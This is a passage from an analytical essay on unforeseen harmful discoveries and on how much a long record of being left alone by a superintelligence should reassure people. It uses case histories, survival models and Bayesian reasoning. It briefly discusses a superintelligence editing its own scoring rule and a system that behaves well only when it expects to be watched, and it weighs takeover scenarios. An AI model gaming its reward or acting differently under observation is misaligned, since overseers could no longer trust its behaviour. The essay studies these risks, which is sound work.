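Even the people who understood this mechanism missed its worst effect. In the early 1980s, computer models predicted that the world would lose only a few per cent of its ozone over many decades. In 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the springtime ozone above their station had already fallen by about 40 per cent. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors. The models did not include the icy clouds that form in the Antarctic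 winter, where harmless chlorine compounds turn into reactive ones on the surfaces of the cloud particles.

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They agreed to halve CFC production, and later amendments ended it almost completely. In 2009 a NASA team simulated a world in which production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. In reality, scientists expect the Antarctic ozone to recover by about 2066. The first CFC replacements that did not deplete ozone at all turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down.

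The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, described in his Nobel lecture how this could have gone worse. Bromine destroys ozone in a similar cycle and, atom for atom, is at least several dozen times as effective as chlorine. If industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, Crutzen said, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Before 1974, nobody had considered what either element would do in the atmosphere, and Crutzen concluded that mankind had been "extremely lucky."

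Crutzen's remark is the strongest evidence in this history for the argument about side effects. Midgley didn't know ozone was at risk, so he didn't choose chlorine over bromine to protect it. The severity of the accident depended on a fact of chemistry that played no part in his decision. But even with bromine, the disaster would have unfolded over years. Some people would probably have survived, and they would have had a strong reason to find out what was happening.

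### Leaded petrol

Midgley had already introduced another harmful product. In 1921 he discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) lists leaded petrol with CFCs, asbestos and the insecticide DDT as inventions whose makers meant to help humanity. He uses the term "the Castle Bravo problem" for such cases, in which people didn't understand a danger well enough until it was too late.

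Leaded petrol doesn't fit that description very well. People had known for two thousand years that lead was poisonous. Workers at the plants that made the additive died in 1924, and public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would spread lead through the cities. A government committee still allowed sales to continue. Algeria, the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, did so in 2021. It took decades to establish how much damage small doses do, especially to children's brains, but the case is mostly evidence that people can keep selling a profitable product for nearly a century after a correct warning about its danger.

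### What the bomb designers left out

The Castle Bravo bomb, tested on 1 March 1954, yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so because its designers had treated lithium-7, which made up most of the bomb's lithium, as inert. According to Nielsen, the excess alone equaled about 600 Hiroshima bombs.

The designers knew that lithium-7 could absorb a neutron, but the product would take nearly a second to decay, and by then the explosion would be over. They overlooked that a very fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, which fuels fusion. The split also leaves a neutron free to cause more reactions.

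The accident was also a discovery about a substance the designers had ignored. Natural lithium is more than 90 per cent lithium-7, and they had spent heavily to enrich the fuel in lithium-6. A second bomb, tested later that month with natural lithium, yielded 11 megatons instead of the expected 4 or so. The test showed that a cheap material once thought nearly useless for bombs was good fuel.

Eight years earlier, physicists had got a far more important question right. Nielsen recalls that in 1946 they seriously investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the air, and concluded that it couldn't. They made pessimistic assumptions about reactions they hadn't measured and showed that the fire would still lose heat faster than it produced it. Because this was an upper limit, it could still hold if they had some of the details wrong. The bomb designers needed to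 predict a yield, so they used their best estimates and dropped a reaction they thought didn't matter, which made their result depend on getting those details right. But the 1946 report ended by calling for further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The error at Castle Bravo was also limited in size, because the fuel in a bomb can release only a limited amount of energy. The designers could be wrong about the yield by a factor of two or three, but not by a factor of a million.

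### Experts and mathematics in 2026

Expert confidence has recently been tested many more times in mathematics. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about the puzzle 3-SAT. The task is to determine whether a logical formula with n variables, built from clauses of three variables each, has a choice of true and false that satisfies every clause. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that the time any method needs must also grow exponentially, at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero.

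The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm's running time is, apart from smaller factors,

2^(O(n·log log n / √log n)).

As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller fraction of n, so the running time is eventually less than 2^(cn) for every c. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those problems may still be hard, as Fortnow points out, but the arguments no longer show that they are.

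Multiplication is a similar case. For millennia people thought the method taught in schools was the fastest, until a 23-year-old found a faster one in 1960 (Murtagh 2026, *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*). In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the best possible method for two n-digit numbers takes about n log n steps. The Australian university UNSW (2019) announced that David Harvey, a mathematician there, and Joris van der Hoeven had found a method that fast. It remained to prove that no method could be faster, according to CNRS's *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers*. No such proof is possible, because an algorithm that OpenAI released in October 2026 beats n log n. Harvey wrote that most people had believed that bound to be optimal.

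Sometimes the experts were too optimistic about what was possible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who expressed "extreme confidence" that two n-by-n tables of numbers could in principle be multiplied in close to n² steps. In October OpenAI found a method that takes about n^(9/4) steps, and in November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent. The method is faster than any known before, but slower than those colleagues thought possible. So a surprise doesn't always give a superintelligence more options than people thought it had.

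Experts were less confident in the Exponential Time Hypothesis than its role in the field would suggest. In 2018 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published rough probabilities for the main open problems, which Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reproduces. He gave the hypothesis a 70 per cent chance of being true, and a stronger version only 25 per cent. The refutation is evidence against people who treated the hypothesis as settled, but Williams's judgement still looks fairly good, because someone who gives claims a 70 per cent chance should expect about three in ten of them to be false.

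Beliefs can also survive because nobody tries hard to disprove them. Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and an AI found a counterexample. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* reports an explanation from the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the AI's work. According to Bloom, most people who had studied the problem agreed with Erdős and so tried to prove the conjecture, while the AI systematically looked for evidence that it was false.

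### From mathematics to matter

These results count against some claims about the physical world much more than others. The main evidence for the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that many clever people had looked for a fast algorithm and failed. The evidence that chemistry can't turn lead into gold is much stronger, because it comes from measurements of how atoms behave. But the claim that nitrogen can't be used to make a dramatically better computer rests mostly on nobody having thought of a way to do it. The events of 2026 are a good reason to trust that kind of claim less. A similar claim has already failed in chemistry, where textbooks taught for decades that xenon doesn't form compounds, until Neil Bartlett made one in 1962.

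A mathematical surprise can also be very important in theory and have no effect on anything people could build. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new 3-SAT algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The visible universe contains about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store an input large enough to benefit.

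The gain in multiplication was even more remote. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists the first new bound as lowering the exponent of the logarithm from 1 to 1 − 1.63 × 10⁻⁵⁵. For two numbers with as many digits as there are atoms in the visible universe, the new method would save about one step in 10⁵⁴, ignoring constant factors, which favour the old method.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, writes in *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) that most, but not all, of the new algorithms are useless at practical sizes. He mentions a rumoured attack on elliptic-curve encryption, which is widely used, that would make some existing systems breakable at very great expense. Encryption is unusual in that its security depends directly on a mathematical problem being hard. In *The Mathocalypse*, an earlier post written just after OpenAI's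 October release, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would eventually find some.

Mathematical discoveries also need no laboratory. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result in that release took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. A computer can then check a proof. Physical experiments are slower, so we should expect a superintelligence to make unforeseen physical discoveries more slowly than mathematical ones, even if there are just as many to find.

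### What frequency the record supports

A list of nasty surprises such as CFCs, lithium-7 and the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't show how common such surprises are. Fortnow made a similar objection in *NP is Hard* (Computational Complexity, 2018) to researchers who had argued that, since complexity theory had produced surprises before, another famous conjecture might also be false. He said they were picking out a few results and ignoring the vast majority of theorems that went as expected. This was like arguing that a ticket is likely to win the lottery because other tickets have won.

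Fortnow also wrote that there had been no surprises on that scale since the early 1990s. This is no longer true, but the objection to cherry-picking doesn't depend on it. The conjecture he was defending, that P and NP are different, is still open.

The same problem affects the cases in this section. People remember CFCs because they nearly caused a catastrophe. Nielsen concedes that for each problem like asbestos or leaded petrol there are "thousands of innovations" whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. To estimate how often discoveries cause harm, we also need to count the ones that harmed nobody.

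Companies have registered about 350,000 chemicals and mixtures for production and use. If we count CFCs as the only case of unforeseen, planet-wide harm, the rate is 1 in 350,000. But a chemical that factories make by the kilogram has no chance of damaging the whole atmosphere. Industry makes about 5,000 chemicals in amounts above a thousand tonnes a year, and if we count only those, the rate is 1 in 5,000.

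If a superintelligence put a thousand new substances into use on a very large scale, the first rate would imply a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one accident like the ozone hole, and the second would imply 18 per cent. Both figures assume that the substances are independent and that the system is about as careful as twentieth-century industry was. Both would rise if we also counted DDT or the chemicals used in non-stick pans, and they depend too much on such choices to be reliable. They also cover only accidents that humanity could survive. No past discovery has ended humanity, but if one had, nobody would be here to record it.

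Better figures exist where failures were recorded. The programme that found taxol tested about 114,000 plant extracts between 1960 and the early 1980s, and its two major successes were taxol and camptothecin, which comes from a Chinese tree. That is about one important cancer drug for every 57,000 extracts. However, the programme tested only whether each extract might fight cancer. An extract that failed could still be useful for something else, and a superintelligence could keep testing the same plants for other uses.

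Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and in October published results on 372 of them, of which 78 were counterexamples. That is 21 per cent of the results and about 2 per cent of all the problems. The true share of false conjectures among the 4,000 could be higher than 2 per cent, because most of the problems are still unsolved. The 21 per cent figure could overstate how often conjectures are false, because a single example is enough to refute a general claim and may be easier to find than a proof. Some of the 78 may have surprised nobody, since experts don't believe every conjecture they work on.

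The history supports the claim that unforeseen uses and harms recur in many fields, and that the great majority of discoveries don't threaten anyone's survival. But none of these figures measures how often an indifferent system would find a reason to destroy the conditions people need.

### Noticing in time

In every physical case here, people eventually noticed the harm and acted on it. They capped the bait harvest, stopped stripping yews for their bark, banned leaded petrol and phased out CFCs. This is a good record, but it depended on the people in charge having some reason to stop. Ozone loss, for example, endangered the executives who sold CFCs as well as their customers. An indifferent system would probably have detected the damage sooner than people, and it would have carried on unless the extra ultraviolet light harmed its machines.

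A system that did care would face a different difficulty. Nielsen points out that humans, a very slow-moving species, discovered all the threats we know about, and that a superintelligence might find new ones ten or a hundred times faster. But faster thinking would not shorten some delays, such as the roughly five years air takes to travel from the ground to the upper stratosphere. If CFC production grows by 10 per cent a year, then by the time a given year's output reaches the ozone, factories are making about 1.6 times as much. If machines double production every year, factories are making 32 times as much by then, and most of what they have already released will stay in the air for decades.

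## Whether a long time of being left alone is evidence of safety

Suppose people have lived alongside a superintelligence for six hundred years without coming to harm. How much this should reassure them depends on how the danger changes over time and on what they believed about it at the start.

### Three models of the danger

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a harmful event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The chance of reaching time t unharmed is

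S(t) = e^(−H(t)),

where H(t) is the total hazard up to that time, or the area under the hazard curve.

In the simplest model, the hazard stays at 0.1 per cent a year. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 0.005 per cent. A constant hazard is "memoryless" (Ord 2023, *The Lindy Effect*), so people who have already survived six hundred years have the same prospects as people who are just starting.

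In the second model, the yearly hazard starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every century. It adds up to 0.1 over the first century, 0.05 over the second and so on, approaching a total of 0.2. The chance of surviving for ever is therefore e^(−0.2), or about 82 per cent. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, measures such cases in "years at risk". Here, the whole future carries the same risk as two centuries at the starting rate.

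In the third model, the hazard is constant but nobody knows how large it is. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession covers this case. It assumes that, before seeing any evidence, people consider every possible chance of getting safely through a century, from 0 to 1, equally likely. The average chance of n safe centuries in a row is then 1/(n + 1), and the average chance of n + m is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of m more safe centuries after n:

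(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

| Model | 1,000 more years | 10,000 more years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1% a year | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Starts at 0.1% a year, halves each century | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Unknown constant, after 6 safe centuries | 41% | 7% | 0 |
| Unknown constant, after 100 safe centuries | 91% | 50% | 0 |

A long time of being left alone is evidence of safety only in the third model. In the other two, people know the hazard from the start. They could calculate on the first day that, after six centuries of halving, they would have a 99.7 per cent chance of surviving for ever.

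The third model's results depend on its starting assumption. With no record, the rule gives people a 50 per cent chance of surviving the first century. If we instead treat every possible yearly chance of survival as equally likely, the chance is 1 in 101. After six hundred safe years the difference is small, with the two versions putting the chance of another safe century at 88 and 86 per cent.

A more important assumption is that the hazard is never exactly zero. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent belief that the system will never harm people, and spreads the other 90 per cent evenly across the possible levels of hazard, as before. That 10 per cent should rise to 44 per cent after six safe centuries and 92 per cent after a hundred. But Ord points out that if people know the hazard is above some minimum, a longer safe record eventually stops improving their prospects.

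Laplace applied the rule of succession to the chance that the Sun will rise tomorrow. He added that someone who understands why it rises should be far more confident than the rule implies. Similarly, people who knew the system's goals and what it was likely to discover could estimate the risk much better than by counting the centuries in which it had left them alone.

### Why the hazard might fall

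*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) discusses a "Russian roulette" model, in which each experiment carries its own risk no matter how quickly experiments are run. If harmful discoveries work this way, a record without disaster should be measured in discoveries instead of years. The system might also run out of useful things to discover. If only 1,000 discoveries remain, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to disaster, people have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving all of them.

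There may be a practically endless supply of possible designs, but a new one changes what the system does only if it is better than those the system already has, and such improvements should become rarer. If the quality of each design is random and independent of the others, the chance that the nth design is the best so far is 1/n. If one in ten of these new bests is harmful to people, each tenfold increase in the number of designs tested carries about a 21 per cent chance of disaster. If the system had tested designs at a steady rate for 600 years, the next tenfold increase would take another 5,400 years.

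That hazard falls over time, but not fast enough for people to survive forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that permanent survival is possible only if the total hazard is finite, and here it grows without limit, though more and more slowly. It could stop growing if the system's machines came so close to the limits of physics that another improvement wouldn't be worth rebuilding them for.

The hazard could also fall because the system moves its work into space. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) lists the energy needed to lift a kilogram away from various bodies, which is about a twentieth as much for the Moon as for the Earth and almost nothing for an asteroid. A system looking for metal would therefore probably mine the Earth late. But by Harry's figures, the asteroid belt, the Moon and Mercury together have only about 6 per cent of the Earth's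 mass, and the system might come back to the Earth for more if it used them up.

Its plans might also stop changing, because a system that has built its industry around one design, and sent copies of that design to other stars, may have little reason to start again.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that in human societies the hazard may rise at first and then fall. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. The same reasoning could apply to a system that cares about people, but an indifferent one has no reason to spend its growing wealth on human safety.

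### Why it might rise

A long safe past can be a poor guide to future safety when the number of risky projects is growing. If the number of new projects doubles every century, each century contains about as many as all the earlier ones combined. If each project also has the same unknown chance of causing disaster, the rule of succession gives people about a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next century, no matter how many centuries they have already survived.

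Ord finds that people can grow more confident of surviving even while the hazard is increasing. If the hazard grows in proportion to time but nobody knows how steeply, people who have survived 10,000 years have about a one in four chance of surviving another 10,000. Their chance would be one in two if the hazard were constant but unknown. Even with the growing hazard, their estimate of the yearly hazard falls as time passes. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as it does in human old age, which is why nobody expects a ninety-year-old to live another ninety years.

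Exponential growth can't continue for long within one solar system. Human energy use could double about 44 times before it equalled the Sun's entire output. At 15 per cent growth a year, this would take about 220 years. Six hundred quiet years are therefore much more reassuring if the system finished growing four centuries ago than if it is still doubling its industry. (Greenblatt's estimates, which stop 300 years after a takeover, could miss most of this later period.)

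The system's goals might also change. A drift in values of one part in a million a year could transform them within a million years. A drift of 10⁻¹⁵ a year would add up to only about a thousandth over a trillion years, though SC2_Alexandros (2025) claims in a post on the forum LessWrong that it would add up to a complete change.

Finally, people might build another superintelligence, or a distant colony of the first one might return with different goals. People could learn little about the new system from the old one's record. Even a small risk of this kind matters if it is permanent, because, as Eubanks shows, any constant chance of total destruction rules out surviving for ever. Adding a hazard of one in a million a year to the halving model lowers the chance of surviving a million years from 82 to 30 per cent, and the chance of surviving ten million to about 0.004 per cent.

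None of the three models fits the whole history of such a system. The hazard seems most likely to rise exponentially while the system's industry is expanding and to fall slowly after that, with a small constant risk from newcomers throughout.

### A system that stops acting

The computer scientist Telmo Menezes argues that some superintelligences would eventually become harmless by themselves. In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) describes a program that solves a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles. The program earns 100 points for putting the tiles in order, minus one for each move, so its best score on a puzzle that takes two moves is 98. If it can edit its scoring rule, it can give itself an infinite score without moving any tiles, and it then has no reason to do anything else.

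Menezes thinks people can't prevent a superintelligence from editing its own scoring rule, because it could defeat any protection they designed. He makes an exception for systems that arise through evolution, since evolution favours those that keep themselves going. A designed system might also start an evolutionary process before it learned to edit its scoring rule. Better protection would give it more time to start one, so Menezes concludes that stronger protection makes a designed system more dangerous.

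The argument depends on the system's goal. Editing the rule is an excellent plan for a system whose goal is the highest score it can register, but a bad one for a system whose goal is to have the tiles in order, because the tiles would stay where they are. Menezes assumes the first kind of system and doesn't show that every designed superintelligence would be like that.

Even if Menezes is right, the system might harm people before it stops. Suppose each year it has a 1 per cent chance of becoming inert and a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a project that kills everyone. The chance that the disaster comes first is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. This estimate assumes that the system's machines stop when it does, but a mining fleet that kept following its last instructions could still strip away the atmosphere.

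### Managing the Sun's fuel

Some plans could take so long that people would learn little about them from even a million quiet years. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and in about a billion years it will make the Earth's surface too hot for life. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien engineering, Hubert Reeves made the first proposal in 1985 for modifying a star. He suggested using nuclear weapons to mix fresh hydrogen into the Sun's core. In the same year, David Criswell described how to prolong a star's life by removing some of its mass, now called star lifting.

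Gently removing mass from the Sun would help people. Scoggins and Kipping (2022) calculate in *Lazarus Stars* that removing about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, roughly a fiftieth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, would keep the Earth's sunlight constant and extend the main part of the Sun's life by 6 to 10 billion years. Harry's more recent simulation, which removes mass faster, extends it by only 0.4 billion years, but keeps the Earth in the habitable zone until 9.2 billion years from now, instead of 1.7 billion.

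Scoggins and Kipping also consider shrinking the Sun to a red dwarf with a tenth of its present mass and feeding the removed hydrogen back in as fuel. The star could then last about 50 trillion years, but it would give off only about a thousandth of the Sun's present light. The Earth would cool to around 50 kelvin, cold enough to freeze the nitrogen in the air. An indifferent system with projects lasting trillions of years might find this worthwhile.

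SC2_Alexandros argues that even a system trying to prolong human existence would dim the Sun very early on. The argument is weak, because such a system could choose the gentler version or keep people warm in some other way. It would also have little reason to hurry, since six hundred years is only about 0.000006% of the Sun's ten-billion-year life. By Scoggins and Kipping's energy estimates, removing nine tenths of the Sun's mass would take between 30 million and 3 billion years, even using the Sun's entire output. People would therefore see the same six quiet centuries whether or not the system planned to dim the Sun.

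A helpful system could also put people in danger over such long periods. Harry proposes keeping the Earth habitable for 9.1 quadrillion years by blocking out the ageing Sun with a giant shade and beaming in artificial sunlight. If the shade failed, everything on Earth would die within hours. The design includes an emergency replacement, but the yearly chance of a fatal failure would have to be below about one in 13 quadrillion for people to have even odds of surviving that long.

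### Only survivors have a record

If a discovery had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the record. Some philosophers and scientists think this makes a safe record weaker evidence than it seems. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, imagine a catastrophe that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Among the histories that still contain people, the share in which the catastrophe happened is

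(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11.

The true chance is 5.5 times as high. This gap grows without limit as the catastrophe becomes deadlier, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people "should have no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly kill everyone. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Bostrom make the same objection to treating the Earth's long survival as evidence that cosmic disasters are rare.

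The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas imagines a Martian who is in no danger and studies the Earth's history. The Martian can reasonably take a long period without disaster as evidence that disasters are rare. Thomas argues that people on Earth know the same facts, so they should reach the same conclusion, even though they couldn't have lived to see a different record.

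We can compare the two views by counting planets. Suppose 500 planets each have a 1 per cent chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone, and another 500 each have a 20 per cent chance. After six centuries, about 471 of the safer planets and 131 of the more dangerous ones still have people. None of the survivors has seen such a disaster, but they all still face some risk. However, 78 per cent of them are on safer planets, up from half at the start, and the average risk across inhabited planets has fallen from 10.5 to about 5 per cent a century. The survivors' record is therefore good evidence of lower risk, even though it could never have included a fatal disaster.

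*Against Anthropic Shadow* contains a similar argument. Across many simulated histories, survivors may underestimate the danger on average, but this doesn't mean they should raise their estimates to account for having survived.

The dispute isn't over. Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many people exist, and expects this assumption to be controversial. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) also recommend using all the evidence while recognising that it could have been different. They find that their main conclusions don't depend on which group of observers people count themselves among, as long as the group is large enough.

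Thomas has the better argument when people have watched a single system since it was built. But selection is a problem if people choose a system because its record is good. In Thomas's example of a Mediterranean diet, ten people who reached 100 on the diet are almost no evidence about it if a researcher went looking for them, but strong evidence if the researcher picked them at random when they were young. Similarly, a company that built a hundred systems and showed people only the quietest would give them little evidence about its methods.

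### Restraint or lack of occasion

Even if selection did not bias the record, a system could have left people alone for reasons other than caring about them. In the nitrogen case, the system does so because it has nothing to gain from the Earth. Until it discovers the new computer, it behaves just as a system that cared about people would.

Suppose people initially think the system is equally likely to be indifferent to their survival or to want it. Even many centuries in which it has no use for anything they need shouldn't change their minds. Then it finds a use for the nitrogen in the Earth's air but takes nitrogen from Venus instead, at some loss to itself. If an indifferent system had a 90 per cent chance of taking the Earth's air and a caring one was certain to spare it, the probability that the system is indifferent falls from 50 to about 9 per cent.

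People whom a superintelligence has left alone should also consider how much it gave up to spare them. If it gave up a billionth of its resources, they still don't know whether it would give up a thousandth.

Whether a system causes smaller harms could be informative much sooner. A system that works near people will have many chances to foul a river, overheat a town or block a harbour. An indifferent one would probably do such things often, because avoiding them would take some effort. Six hundred years of working near people without causing such harm would therefore be much better evidence of restraint than the same period spent mining asteroids.

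People could check whether the occasions for harm are running out by tracking how often the system changes its major plans, how much each discovery improves its machines, and how fast its use of energy and materials is growing. If all three had stayed close to zero for centuries, it would be more plausible that the risk of harm was falling, even if the system were indifferent to people.

Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if the system has something to fear. It might spare people because they could still damage it, or because another powerful system would object. The most useful evidence comes from occasions when it could have gained by harming people without being caught or punished, but people may have trouble recognising these occasions, especially if the system expects to be watched.

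## How to give a probability to a danger nobody has described

People can't learn much from six hundred years without harm unless they start with some probability that the system will find a harmful plan. They can at least debate that probability for plans they know about, such as building a Dyson sphere that freezes the Earth. It is harder to assign a probability to a plan nobody has described, because the standard method for weighing evidence requires a complete list of possibilities.

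### The missing hypothesis

In Bayesian reasoning, a person lists the hypotheses that might be true, gives each a probability, and multiplies that probability by how strongly the hypothesis predicted the evidence. The person then rescales the results to add up to one. This is correct only if the true hypothesis is on the list.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, give the example of a food inspector testing a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that 1 per cent of the dishes from a careful kitchen carry it, and 20 per cent of those from a careless one. All five dishes she tests are positive. If she began by thinking the two kinds of kitchen equally likely, the odds are now 3.2 million to one that this kitchen is careless. Then she realizes that her test strips might be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive. If she had given that possibility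 a probability of 1 per cent at the start, its probability would now be 98 per cent.

A catch-all is the hypothesis "something not on our list". The blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces a 1962 discussion in which statisticians argued about whether it solves the problem. George Barnard objected that nobody can list all the hypotheses. Leonard Savage replied that anyone can complete a list by adding "something else", which usually has a very small probability. Barnard then asked how likely a penny is to come up heads if "something else" is true. Nobody can say, so the evidence can't count for or against it. When Dennis Lindley proposed calling its probability ε, the usual symbol for a tiny quantity, Barnard answered that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance" and that ε could be anything up to 1.

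Barnard's objection applies to the catch-all hypothesis that the system will eventually find a harmful plan that isn't on anyone's list. If the discovery takes ten thousand years, six hundred quiet years are very likely, but if it takes fifty, they are unlikely. The quiet record therefore can't change the probability of the catch-all without an assumption about how long the discovery takes.

Savage pointed out that a question can also leave out possibilities without making the omission obvious. Someone who asks for the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal, assumes that it melts, but it might turn straight into gas. Similarly, someone who asks which of the Earth's materials a superintelligence would want leaves out projects that would ruin the Earth without using any of it.

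According to Wenmackers and Romeijn, the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that scientists should include a catch-all hypothesis but not give it a probability. In *Vindication*, Shimony sets out a related principle that any seriously proposed hypothesis should start with a high enough probability to have a chance of being preferred to its rivals. This protects unpopular ideas once somebody proposes them, but it doesn't help with a danger that nobody has proposed.

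Giving the catch-all a number creates a problem for later theories. The philosopher John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, and complained that later ones would get less and less. If the catch-all starts at 20 per cent and each new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth starts with only 0.02 per cent, however good it is. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by leaving the catch-all's probability open, but all their other probabilities then hold only on the condition that the list is complete. That is enough for a scientist comparing two theories, but not for someone deciding whether to build a superintelligence, because that decision may depend mainly on the catch-all's probability.

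### Theories that past scientists failed to think of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford's "new induction", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, gives a reason to think the catch-all should sometimes be large. When Aristotle's mechanics was dominant, the evidence of the day also supported the mechanics of Descartes, Newton and Einstein, but nobody had thought of those theories yet. Stanford argues that scientists in nearly every field have repeatedly been in this position, and that today's scientists probably are too.

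Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, accepts the argument for particular cases but not for science as a whole. The argument casts doubt on conclusions that scientists reach by ruling out every rival they can think of and accepting what remains. This method of elimination is reliable when the list of candidates is complete. If only five people were in a locked manor and four have alibis, the fifth is the murderer. Magnus also denies that an unimagined theory always had as much support as the accepted one. A physicist in 1785 couldn't have shown that special relativity was false, but no measurement gave any reason to take it seriously.

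People conclude by elimination that an indifferent system would never need our air. They consider the uses of air they can think of and find a better source for each, but this leaves out uses nobody has thought of. The limit on how powerful chemical explosives can be follows from the strength of chemical bonds, so it covers even explosives nobody has imagined.

How much a failed search should reassure people depends on how good the search was. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, derives a formula for this. Let a be the probability, before anyone looks, that no harmful plan of some kind exists, and let f be the chance that people would have found one if it did. If they have looked and found nothing, the probability that none exists is

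a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − f)).

Suppose the probability that no dangerous plan exists starts at 50 per cent, and a search then finds none. The probability rises to 91 per cent if the search would have found nine in ten such plans, but only to 53 per cent if it would have found one in ten.

Dellsén uses the formula to argue, against Stanford, that a theory a large community has worked on for a long time is less likely to have an unnoticed rival than the theories Stanford takes from history. This argument supports Carroll's Core Theory well, because thousands of physicists have spent decades trying to disprove it, but it gives little support to the claim that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth, because few people have looked for such uses, and not for long. If Arbital is right that people tend to overlook plans they would dislike, f is lower still.

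Stanford's argument concerns theories, but an unforeseen option may need no new theory. Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* applies the argument to other things scientists fail to imagine, including instruments, methods and experiments. That version is closer to the nitrogen computer, which might use only known physics. Mizrahi objects that the same induction would apply to philosophy, because past philosophers failed to think of serious objections to their own arguments. If so, the case for worrying about unforeseen options probably has unforeseen objections too. That is a reason to be less confident both in the danger and in the arguments that people are safe.

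### When a new possibility turns up

*Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), proposes the most discussed rule for revising probabilities when someone thinks of a possibility that wasn't on their list. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some possibilities, and their probability passes to the rest. Under reverse Bayesianism, a new possibility takes the same fraction of probability from each old one, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same. The paper's examples include Columbus, who presumably considered reaching India, turning back and drowning, but could not have considered finding a new continent.

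Suppose people give a 60 per cent chance that the system's next big mining project will be on Mercury, 30 per cent that it will be in the asteroid belt and 10 per cent to the moons of the outer planets. Then they realize that it might instead mine the Earth's atmosphere, and give this 20 per cent. The old figures shrink to 48, 24 and 8 per cent, which keeps their ratio at 6 to 3 to 1.

The rule gives no way to arrive at the 20 per cent. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty and colleagues (2021) point out that the rule leaves the new probabilities partly undetermined, and they add an assumption to narrow them down.

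The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the ratios between your old probabilities should sometimes change when you learn of a new possibility. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had told you she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning your surprise party, which had not occurred to you. The affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, though you had already considered both possibilities.

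The mining example has the same problem. Anyone who thinks of mining the air will also think of nitrogen. Saturn's moon Titan has a thick nitrogen atmosphere, while Mercury has almost none. The outer moons should therefore become more probable relative to Mercury, contrary to the rule.

Defenders of the rule can split the change into two steps, one that adds the new possibility and keeps the ratios, and another that revises them. Steele and Stefánsson consider this artificial, because the person receives no new evidence that would explain the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also uses two stages, but first changes what the person is aware of and then extends their probabilities. In a model by Schipper (2025), people who doubt their original probabilities even slightly may discard them when a new possibility appears. The rule therefore works best when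 the new possibility doesn't affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other, which would rarely be the case when someone discovers a new use for a common material.

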